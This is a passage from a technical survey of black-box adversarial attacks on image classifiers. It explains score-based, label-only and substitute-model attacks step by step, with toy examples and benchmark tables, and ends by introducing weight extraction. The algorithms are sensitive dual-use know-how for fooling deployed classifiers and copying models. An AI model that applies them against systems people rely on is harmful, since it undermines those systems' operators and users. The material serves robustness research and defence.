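ResNet-50 is another ImageNet network. Guo and colleagues limited the number of steps, not the size of the perturbation, so the L2 norms here are measured results. A few difficult images raise the average query counts. The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with waves. Waves need fewer queries on most images, but for some images no combination of smooth waves seems to work. About 2.5% of the targeted SimBA-DCT attacks had not succeeded after 60,000 queries.

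A better set of directions may not help much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a set from the gradients of real networks. These directions clearly beat single pixels but did no better overall than the smooth waves, which were sometimes slightly ahead.

### Random squares

SimBA's steps are small, and the attacker can never undo one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also accept or reject random changes, but each change is as large as the perturbation limit allows. Under an L-infinity limit, the attack works as follows:

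1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full limit at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, pick up or down at random and shift the whole square that way by the full limit, replacing whatever perturbation was there.
3. Send the new image. Keep the square if it lowers the margin, which is the original class's score minus the highest other score.
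4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the margin falls below zero, because the label has then changed.

The attacker thus uses one query to decide whether to keep a square. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so mistakes are not permanent. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the squares start 50 pixels wide, shrink to 35 after ten queries, and reach 3 near the end of a 10,000-query attack.

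The shape of the patch matters because the first layer of an image network usually processes the image through small square windows, and a patch has the greatest effect on a window it covers completely. A 4-by-4-pixel square fully covers four different 3-by-3 windows, while a 2-by-8 strip of the same area covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that squares fully cover the most windows for a given area.

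They also tested how much each choice contributes, on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each square a single sign per colour reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

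### The attacks on equal terms

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, perturbation limits and query budgets differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several attacks on the same ImageNet networks with at most 10,000 queries per image. All the attacks were untargeted, and the average query counts include only successful attacks.

| Limit | Attack | Inception v3: failures | Inception v3: average queries | ResNet-50: failures | ResNet-50: average queries |
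|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| L-infinity 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| L-infinity 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |
| L2 5 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 6.8% | 939 |
| L2 5 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 12.7% | 582 |
| L2 5 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 0.7% | 616 |

Under the L-infinity limit, the two methods that don't estimate the gradient beat the one that does. Under the L2 limit, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647 on the Inception v3 images where all three L2 attacks succeeded. SimBA-DCT seems to need fewer queries overall only because it fails on the harder images.

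The L2 limit is much stricter than the other one. Changing every number in an Inception v3 input by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of about 26, five times the limit in the lower half of the table. This largely explains why the L2 attacks need more queries.

The L-infinity test may be too easy. Square Attack needed a median of one query against a version of VGG16, so its initial random stripes fooled the network on about half the images before the attacker had learned anything about it. Results for untargeted attacks within 0.05 on an undefended network are therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of targeted attacks, which must make the network give a chosen wrong label. SimBA needed nearly five times as many queries for its targeted attacks as for its untargeted ones.

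### When scores are more useful than gradients

Training a network on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, can make it harder to fool. Both score-based and white-box attacks do much worse against such networks, and the gap between them is often small. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used SignHunter to attack an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. With an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and up to 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the network's accuracy to 47.16%. The best white-box attack known at the time reduced it to 44.71%.

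A score-based attack sometimes beats a white-box attack that follows the gradient. Some defences leave the adversarial examples in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, for instance by making the score almost flat around each image. This is called gradient masking. Square Attack can still find the examples because it makes jumps large enough to leave the flat region.

Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST network trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations. They attacked it under an L2 limit of 2.5. A standard white-box attack, restarted 100 times from different points, reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in one run of at most 10,000 queries. SimBA and SignHunter, which also never estimate slopes by tiny nudges, reduced it only to 75.8% and 94.9%. An attack that avoids the gradient therefore still has to try the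 right kinds of change.

### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

All these methods date from 2017 to 2019, and researchers still build on them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* both divide score-based attacks into gradient estimation and random search. The first paper considers score-based attacks generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against.

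In untargeted tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries on Inception v3 and 11 on ResNet-50. These medians leave little room for improvement on the standard untargeted test, but *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) still lists query efficiency as an open problem for score-based attacks. It can remain a problem because targeted attacks and attacks on hardened networks still need many more queries.

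In an untargeted attack, an attacker who only lowers the "cat" score may push the image towards "dog" in one step and "fox" in the next, so that neither class overtakes "cat" for a long time. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tries to make untargeted attacks more like targeted ones by having the attacker choose one wrong class early and push towards it from then on. Square Attack already gets some of this benefit from its margin, which compares the original class's score with that of its closest rival. If the attacker replaces the margin with cross-entropy, a common training loss that depends only on the correct class's score, the attack starts to drift between wrong classes.

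Other researchers allow perturbations that are large in the usual norms. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs searches such as Square Attack inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker changes the generator's compressed description of the picture instead of the pixels, so the result still looks like a natural photograph.

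These changes are large by the older measures. The altered images have a PSNR of roughly 21.5 to 23 dB, well below the 30 dB that the BOWS contest required. At 23 dB, a typical pixel value has changed by about 0.07, which is more than the L-infinity limit of 0.05 for any pixel. But the altered images scored slightly better than the untouched photographs on NIQE, an automatic measure of how natural an image looks. An attack like this can succeed without anyone noticing and still count as a failure under the perturbation limits used in the 2019 comparisons.

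## What can an attacker do with the predicted label alone?

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope in the usual way, because a small change to the input rarely changes the label. Suppose a toy classifier takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs "cat" if 3x + 4y is below 10 and "dog" otherwise. The original input is (0, 0), and the nearest "dog" is at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2 away. Raising x by 0.01 still gives "cat", as does every other change shorter than 2, so these queries don't show the attacker which direction leads to "dog".

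Longer random changes don't help much on a real image. If the boundary is flat, a typical random change to an ImageNet-sized input has to be nearly 400 times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary, and half of all random changes point away from the boundary and never reach it.

At a point on the boundary between "dog" and "cat", small changes in about half of all directions give "dog" and the rest give "cat", so each label shows the attacker which side of the boundary a direction leads to.

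### A random walk along the boundary

The first label-only attack to work on ImageNet networks was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Random noise will do for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack needs an image of the target class. The attacker then repeats three moves:

1. Take a random step sideways, to an image that is exactly as far from the original as the current one.
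2. Query the classifier, and undo the step if the image is no longer adversarial.
3. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it is still adversarial.

In the toy example, suppose the attacker has reached (3.33, 0), on the boundary. A sideways step in one direction leads to (3.32, 0.33), which is still "dog". Moving 5% closer to the original from there gives (3.15, 0.32), also "dog", so the attacker keeps this point. A sideways step in the other direction leads to (3.32, −0.33), which is "cat", so the attacker undoes the step.

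The attacker adjusts the step lengths during the search. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should succeed. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens them. The attacker adjusts the length of the moves towards the original similarly, and the search ends when those moves have shrunk to almost nothing.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's perturbations had a median squared L2 norm less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. This comparison favors the Boundary Attack because Brendel and colleagues left the white-box attack at its default settings. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) tuned the white-box attack for each image and reached an average L2 norm of 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

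The attack's main drawback is that it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. But an attacker who needs only a convincing image can stop much earlier. In one targeted attack, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

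The Boundary Attack is immune to gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues tried it on an MNIST network trained by defensive distillation, a method that leaves the gradients too small to follow. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on this network, but the Boundary Attack still worked, and its median squared perturbation was only about 17% larger than on an ordinary network.

### Turning labels into a distance

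OPT, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, picks a direction from the original image and measures the distance, g, that the image must move in that direction before its label changes. This distance changes smoothly even though the label does not. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g, much as the blind Newton attack on watermarks did in 2006.

In the toy example, a ray from (0, 0) at angle θ meets the boundary at a distance of

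g(θ) = 10 / (3 cos θ + 4 sin θ)

At angle 0, the distance is 3.33. At 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, it is about 2.95. The slope is therefore about −3.8 per radian, so increasing the angle shortens the distance. A step size of 0.2 takes the attacker to 0.76 radian, or 43 degrees, where the distance is 2.03. The minimum distance is 2, at 53 degrees.

The attacker doesn't know the formula and has to find each distance by querying. For the first direction, they move outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval to locate the boundary. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the attacker starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then halves the last interval in the same way. With real images, OPT estimates the slope by averaging over 20 random changes of direction.

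If g is smooth, the attack provably reaches a direction that no tiny adjustment can improve, though it may not be the best direction overall. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to the size of the input. On ResNet-50, the average L2 norm of OPT's perturbations fell from 6.98 after about 71,000 queries to 3.11 after about 237,000. With about 30,000 queries per input, OPT also found small perturbations for boosted decision trees, which have no gradient for even a white-box attacker to follow.

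The attacker uses most of these queries to measure distances more precisely than necessary. To decide whether a new direction is better, the attacker only has to go the old distance along it and send one query. In the example, going 3.33 along the ray at 0.1 radian gives "dog", so the boundary must be closer on that ray. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses this shortcut to test many random changes of direction with one query each, and combines the answers into an estimate of the slope.

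### Searching over plus and minus signs

Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker can simplify the search further by shifting every pixel value by the same amount and choosing only whether to raise or lower each one. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) combines this idea with ray search. Its directions are lists of plus and minus signs, and g is the smallest shift that changes the label.

RayS starts with a plus for every pixel value and flips ever smaller blocks of signs, as SignHunter does, but it keeps a flip only if g falls. In the four-pixel example used for SignHunter, with gradient (3, −1, −2, −4), suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by 1. Four plus signs never change the label. Flipping all of them brings g to 0.25, flipping the first half back brings it to 0.125, and flipping the second pixel again brings it to 0.1, the minimum.

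RayS never estimates a gradient, and it does very well in untargeted attacks. In tests reported in *GuidedRay*, it fooled an ImageNet network on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, compared with 12.6% for HopSkipJump. Chen and Gu found several supposedly robust networks whose accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, a standard white-box attack.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

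The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failed step also shows where the boundary lies. In HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues use both kinds of answer to estimate the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. Each round has three parts:

1. Halve the line between the current adversarial image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Nudge this point in random directions, 100 of them in the first round and more in later rounds. Add up the directions that give an adversarial image and subtract those that do not. The total approximates the normal.
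3. Step away from the boundary along the estimated normal. In round t, first try a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the image is adversarial.

Suppose the attacker is at (3.33, 0) in the toy example and tries four tiny nudges.

| Direction of the nudge | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Dog | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Dog | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Dog | (0.8, 0.6) |
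| (0.6, −0.8) | Cat | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The contributions add up to (1.2, 2.4), which points at 63 degrees, while the true normal points at 53 degrees. A step of 3.33 in the estimated direction leads to (4.82, 2.98). Repeatedly halving the segment from there back to the original finds a boundary point 2.15 away from the original, so one round has removed most of the excess distance.

With a real image, the estimate is far less accurate. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this kind of estimate. With q perpendicular directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d. For 100 directions and an ImageNet-sized input, the cosine is about 0.021, or an angle of almost 89 degrees.

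Knowing the exact slopes along the same 100 directions would raise the cosine only to about 0.026. So at the boundary, a label is nearly as useful as a score for finding the normal. But unlike a score-based attacker, a label-only attacker has to return to the boundary in every round.

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Boundary Attack and OPT on 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original image.

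| Attack on ResNet-50 | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 means a typical change of about six brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value, and 0.84 means about half a level. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, it was still improving after 25,000 queries.

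Targeted attacks start from an arbitrary image of the target class. Chen and colleagues suspected that an unlucky starting image could trap the search far from the best solution. They also pointed out that all label-only attacks of the time depended on queries near the decision boundary, so a classifier that answered "unknown" there could disrupt them.

### Fewer dimensions and flatter boundaries

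An attacker can also save queries by searching fewer dimensions. The squared cosine is inversely proportional to d, so the same number of directions gives a better estimate of the normal when d is smaller. QEBA, a 2020 attack, applies this to HopSkipJump by drawing the random directions from a smaller set, such as small patterns enlarged to the size of the image or smooth waves.

Suppose the attacker uses patterns of 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges them to 224 by 224. The attacker then chooses 9,408 numbers, a sixteenth of the original 150,528. If the normal consisted entirely of such patterns, the cosine would be four times as large, about 0.08. In practice, the attacker loses any part of the normal that can't be built from these patterns, but the cosine still increases if they capture more than a sixteenth of the normal's squared length.

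GeoDA, from the same year, can also draw its directions from smooth patterns, and it too relies on the boundary being nearly flat around a typical image. If the boundary is flat, the normal at any point on it gives the shortest path from the original image to the boundary, so the attacker can start at the original and search along the estimated normal. In the toy example, searching along the rough estimate of 63 degrees reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.03, closer than HopSkipJump's 2.15.

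### Searching along a circle

*SurFree* (2020) also treats the boundary as flat but does not estimate its normal. The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line segment from the original to the current boundary point. In the plane containing the segment and that direction, they draw a circle with the segment as its diameter.

The circle is useful because the shortest path from the original to a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so the original, the current point and the nearest boundary point in the plane form a right-angled triangle. By the converse of Thales's theorem, the nearest boundary point, where the right angle is, lies on the circle.

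In the toy example, the circle runs through (0, 0) and (3.33, 0). The attacker first tries the points on the circle that are 30 degrees to either side, as seen from the original. The point (2.5, 1.44) is "dog" and (2.5, −1.44) is "cat", so the attacker continues on the "dog" side. A binary search over the angle finds the last "dog" on the circle at (1.2, 1.6), which is also the nearest "dog" to the original anywhere. A real image has many thousands of perpendicular directions, so the attacker needs a new circle for each one and usually gains only a little from it. But a circle takes only a few queries, so the attacker can make progress at once, while HopSkipJump needs about 100 queries before its first step.

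SurFree's early lead over HopSkipJump doesn't seem to last. Xu and colleagues ran both attacks, along with QEBA and GeoDA, on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | Inception-v4: 10,000 queries | Swin: 2,000 queries | Swin: 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
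| GeoDA | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| SurFree | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |

SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000. QEBA was the best of the four in every column. GeoDA improved a lot early but then slowed, and on the Swin Transformer it finished well behind HopSkipJump. This would be expected if a flat boundary is a good approximation for the first large steps but too crude for the later small ones. Xu and colleagues list GeoDA as running without a reduced search space, so this test does not show how well it does with one.

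### From a million queries to a few hundred

The published query counts fell by a factor of several thousand between 2017 and 2020, but they measure different things.

| Attack | Queries per image | Result on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | 1.2 million on average | The search had converged |
| OPT (2018) | 71,000 to 237,000 on average | Average L2 distance of 6.98 to 3.11 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 5,000 | Median L2 distance of 2.30 |
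| RayS (2020) | 263 at the median | L-infinity distance of at most 0.05 |

The figure for RayS comes from a later test in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that test, the attacker could stop as soon as the perturbation was within the limit, and an L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to about 19. The Boundary Attack ran until it could find no further improvement.

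Progress looks smaller, but still large, when attacks are compared on the same test. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, HopSkipJump came closer to the original image after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did after 20,000. Results from separate papers are harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues reported an average distance of 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues reported a median of 2.71 after 20,000. The two groups used different images, and a few difficult images can raise an average without affecting the median.

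### Adding momentum to ray search

Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, speeds up Sign-OPT by giving the search momentum. The attacker keeps two directions, the current one and a second that accumulates earlier updates. In each round, they mix the two to guess where the search is heading, estimate the slope of g there, and use that estimate to update both directions. A variant called PARS-OPT also tests directions taken from the gradients of substitute models.

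In theory, the gap between the current distance and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. But the proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that g is convex, so that the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a neural network, the distance to the boundary may not be convex.

The experiments used the same 1,000 images and two networks as before. ARS-OPT-S is the version that draws its random directions from 56-by-56-pixel patterns. PARS-OPT had two substitute models for each target. The figures are again mean L2 distances.

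| Attack | Inception-v4: untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4: targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin: untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin: targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.1 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, especially on the Swin Transformer. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it made the result slightly worse, and all of the improvement came from the smaller search space. QEBA, which was five years older and had no momentum, still did slightly better there, at 3.7, than ARS-OPT-S.

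Substitute models helped most when queries were scarce. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT, which uses a substitute, reached a distance of 9.9 after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.0 for ARS-OPT-S, which doesn't use one. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, though, ARS-OPT-S did better.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. With 10,000 queries and an L2 limit of about 12, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%.

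### Starting from a better guess

RayS begins with a plus for every pixel value, which is usually a poor guess. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack, from January 2026, derives its first direction from the image itself, without a single query:

1. Divide the image into small blocks and describe each block as a mixture of waves, using the discrete cosine transform.
2. Measure how much the strength of each wave varies from block to block.
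3. Generate random waves that vary by the same amounts, turn them back into pixel values, and keep only the signs.

This works because networks tend to be most sensitive to the waves that vary most in ordinary images, mainly the smooth ones. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 in these directions, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction and more than 0.3 with random noise. An attacker who starts at 0.078 needs only a small further reduction to meet a limit of 0.05.

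The resulting pattern consists of runs of neighbouring pixel values with the same sign. DPAttack flips the sign of whole runs, so on ImageNet it has to choose about 6,000 to 20,000 signs instead of 150,528. It flips two groups at a time and checks each with one query at the current distance, an idea from an earlier attack, ADBA. It measures distances more precisely only when a flip looks promising.

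Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The table gives the success rates on ResNet-50.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
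| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

With a budget of 5,000 queries, DPAttack needed a median of 39 and an average of 180. Square Attack, which uses the scores, had needed a median of 11 and an average of 73 on the same type of network with the same limit. For this easy kind of attack, an attacker without the scores now needs only a few times as many queries.

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, so at least half their images were well within 0.05. Liu and colleagues used different images, but that is unlikely to explain a drop to 21%. They may have used a version of the attack, or settings, better suited to the L2 norm. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is more informative because both were designed for L-infinity limits.

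DPAttack's advantage is smaller on adversarially trained networks. Within 1,000 queries, it fooled such a network on 48.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 44.5% for RayS. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%.

The paper's theorems compare search strategies but don't give the number of queries a given network will withstand. One shows that trying enough random sign patterns will produce one that roughly agrees with the gradient. For a small CIFAR-10 image, an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 would take about 15 trillion patterns. Another shows that flipping whole runs does at least as well on average as flipping RayS's fixed halves and quarters, provided that the gradient's signs also form coherent blocks. But Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, the largest 2% of gradient entries form blocks only about one pixel long. The better evidence for flipping runs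 is an experiment in which they started from the same direction and changed only the search. Flipping runs aligned the direction with the gradient faster.

### Reaching a chosen class

Sign-based attacks have more trouble when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Most directions eventually lead to some other class, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but most never reach the target class. *GuidedRay* reports that RayS failed on all 1,000 ImageNet images in a targeted test, even with 5,000 queries per image and a generous L-infinity limit of 0.2.

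GuidedRay starts with an image of the target class. It subtracts the original image from this one and uses the sign of the difference at each pixel value as a direction. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of those taken from images of other classes.

To get more candidates from one image, the attacker adds noise to it, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours. They test each candidate with a single query, moving along its signs by the L2 distance between the altered image and the original. If the answer is the target class, the attacker halves the distance to find the boundary and continues with RayS's search. Otherwise, they try another candidate. This test may reject a direction that would have worked at a different distance, but it avoids using many queries to search directions that don't reach the target class.

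The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks with one target-class image. The L-infinity limit was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10: 5,000 queries | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | ImageNet: 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

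Trying many different directions matters more than starting from the right kind of image. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a first direction based on a target-class image improved it only modestly. Using more target-class images helps greatly because they provide more varied candidates. With 30 of them, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%.

GuidedRay and RayS performed almost equally well in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where a suitable direction is easy to find. Both succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries.

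Targeted label-only attacks are still difficult, even on undefended networks. Given one image of the target class, GuidedRay failed on most of the ImageNet photographs even with a limit of 0.2, which lets every pixel value change by up to 51 of 255 brightness levels and is easy to see. On CIFAR-10 networks trained adversarially, with the limit at 0.03, it succeeded on only 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, and no other attack tested there exceeded 1.3%.

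## Does it help to copy the model first?

An attacker can use queries to build a copy of the classifier, compute gradients on the copy, and send the oracle only the finished adversarial example rather than every trial image. The copy may be a substitute model that roughly agrees with the oracle, or one that reproduces the oracle's weights almost exactly. A rough copy of a simple classifier can take under a thousand queries, while a near-exact copy takes tens of thousands even for a tiny network.

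### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied classifiers from their labels alone, without their training data. For handwritten digits, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of realistic images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the oracle for the label of each image.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
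4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for the oracle's label. Shift every pixel by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its slope, and add the shifted image to the set.
5. Ask the oracle to label the new images, retrain the substitute, and return to step 4.

Step 4 puts the new images where the substitute's output changes fastest, because extra labels are most useful there. When Papernot and colleagues queried the oracle with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

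The set of images doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can create new images from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. If each round from the fourth on adds 400 images, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Finally, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and hopes the resulting adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool the oracle.

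### Attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested this on three online services that trained classifiers for their customers. They uploaded MNIST digits to each service, which trained a model on them and kept its details hidden. The targets were therefore the researchers' own digit classifiers, not products that anyone relied on.

The table shows how often each model mislabelled adversarial examples with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The last column is for substitutes that used logistic regression, which computes each class's score from a weighted sum of the pixels.

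| Service | Queries | Neural-network substitute | Logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 9,600 | 84.24% | Not tested |
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The MetaMind attack started from 150 images in the MNIST test set. The researchers also tried starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That set grew to 6,400 queries, and the rate was still 78.72%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simple substitute did so well there after only 800 queries.

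These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because the models already mislabelled 5% to 8% of the unaltered digits. A limit of 0.3 also allows changes large enough to make the attack easier. SignHunter, the score-based attack that searches for signs, fooled an ordinary MNIST network within the same limit after an average of 12 queries.

A substitute can be inaccurate and still useful, as long as its scores change in similar directions to the target model's near the images under attack. The two MetaMind substitutes labelled only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the model they imitated. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

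### Why transfer fails

The toy classifier from earlier outputs "dog" when 3x + 4y is at least 10 and "cat" otherwise. If the attacker's substitute has learned 4x + 3y instead, with the same threshold, the point nearest (0, 0) that it labels "dog" is (1.6, 1.2). At that point 3x + 4y is only 9.6, so the oracle still outputs "cat" and the example doesn't transfer.

The attacker can fix this by lengthening the perturbation by 5%, which leads to (1.68, 1.26), where the oracle's total is 10.08 and its answer is "dog". The two models' directions differ by only 16 degrees here. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.1, the perturbation would have to be ten times as long as the shortest one that works. This is one reason transfer attacks use larger perturbations than attacks that query the oracle throughout.

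For a targeted attack, moving further in the substitute's direction may not help. Suppose the oracle has a third class, "fox", with a score of 5x + 2y, while "dog" scores 3x + 4y and "cat" always scores 10. In the substitute's direction, "fox" gains 26 points for every 24 that "dog" gains, so an attacker who wants "dog" eventually gets "fox" and never "dog", although "dog" is only 2 away in the right direction. An untargeted attacker would count "fox" as a success.

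The MetaMind results were similar. As the perturbations grew, the model labelled most altered digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit. With a perturbation limit of 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, so the attack would have been little use to someone who wanted a 3 labelled as a 7.

Differences in architecture also reduce transfer. In a local test with a limit of 0.4, 75.74% of examples transferred when the substitute had the same architecture as the oracle, but only 43.48% did with the worst of eight other architectures. Papernot and colleagues consider this effect limited, and it may be for an attacker who wants to cause many errors, but it matters more to one who needs a particular image to be misclassified.

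Transfer almost disappeared when the oracle had been trained on strong adversarial examples. With a limit of 0.3 in both training and attack, 93.55% of the examples fooled the substitute but only 1.31% fooled the oracle. When the training limit was 0.15, the substitute's examples fooled the oracle 38.54% of the time, compared with 10.12% for examples made with the oracle's own gradient, because the weaker training had masked that gradient.

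### Letting the substitute suggest the queries

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker can't correct the substitute's mistakes. In a hybrid attack, they use the substitute to choose changes to the image and the oracle's answers to decide which to keep. An attacker who sees scores can move the image a small step along the substitute's gradient and query the oracle once. If the score for the correct class falls, they keep the step and compute a new gradient. If it doesn't, they can try a random direction instead. An attacker who sees only labels can start the search from the substitute's adversarial example, or include the substitute's gradient among the directions they test at the decision boundary.

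Even a poor substitute can save many queries. Suppose its gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the oracle's on an ImageNet-sized input. By Xu and colleagues' formula for label-only estimates, an attacker testing random directions would need about 2,400 queries to find an equally good direction. Computing the substitute's gradient takes no queries, and if the substitute is a network someone else has published, the attacker doesn't need any to train it either.

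A substitute model helps less as the attack goes on, because the attacker learns more from the target's answers while the substitute's errors remain. PARS-OPT, which tests substitutes' gradients during a label-only search, benefited most from them when it had few queries.

### The weights as a secret key

A substitute imitates the oracle's behaviour on typical inputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) instead tried to recover the oracle's weights. They argued that this is a chosen-plaintext attack on an unusual cipher, with the weights as its secret key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so it would be surprising if neural networks, which nobody designs for that purpose, withstood them.

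Block ciphers and neural networks also have similar structures. A block cipher encrypts fixed-size blocks of data by alternating linear steps, which mix the whole block, with small nonlinear ones. A simple neural network alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

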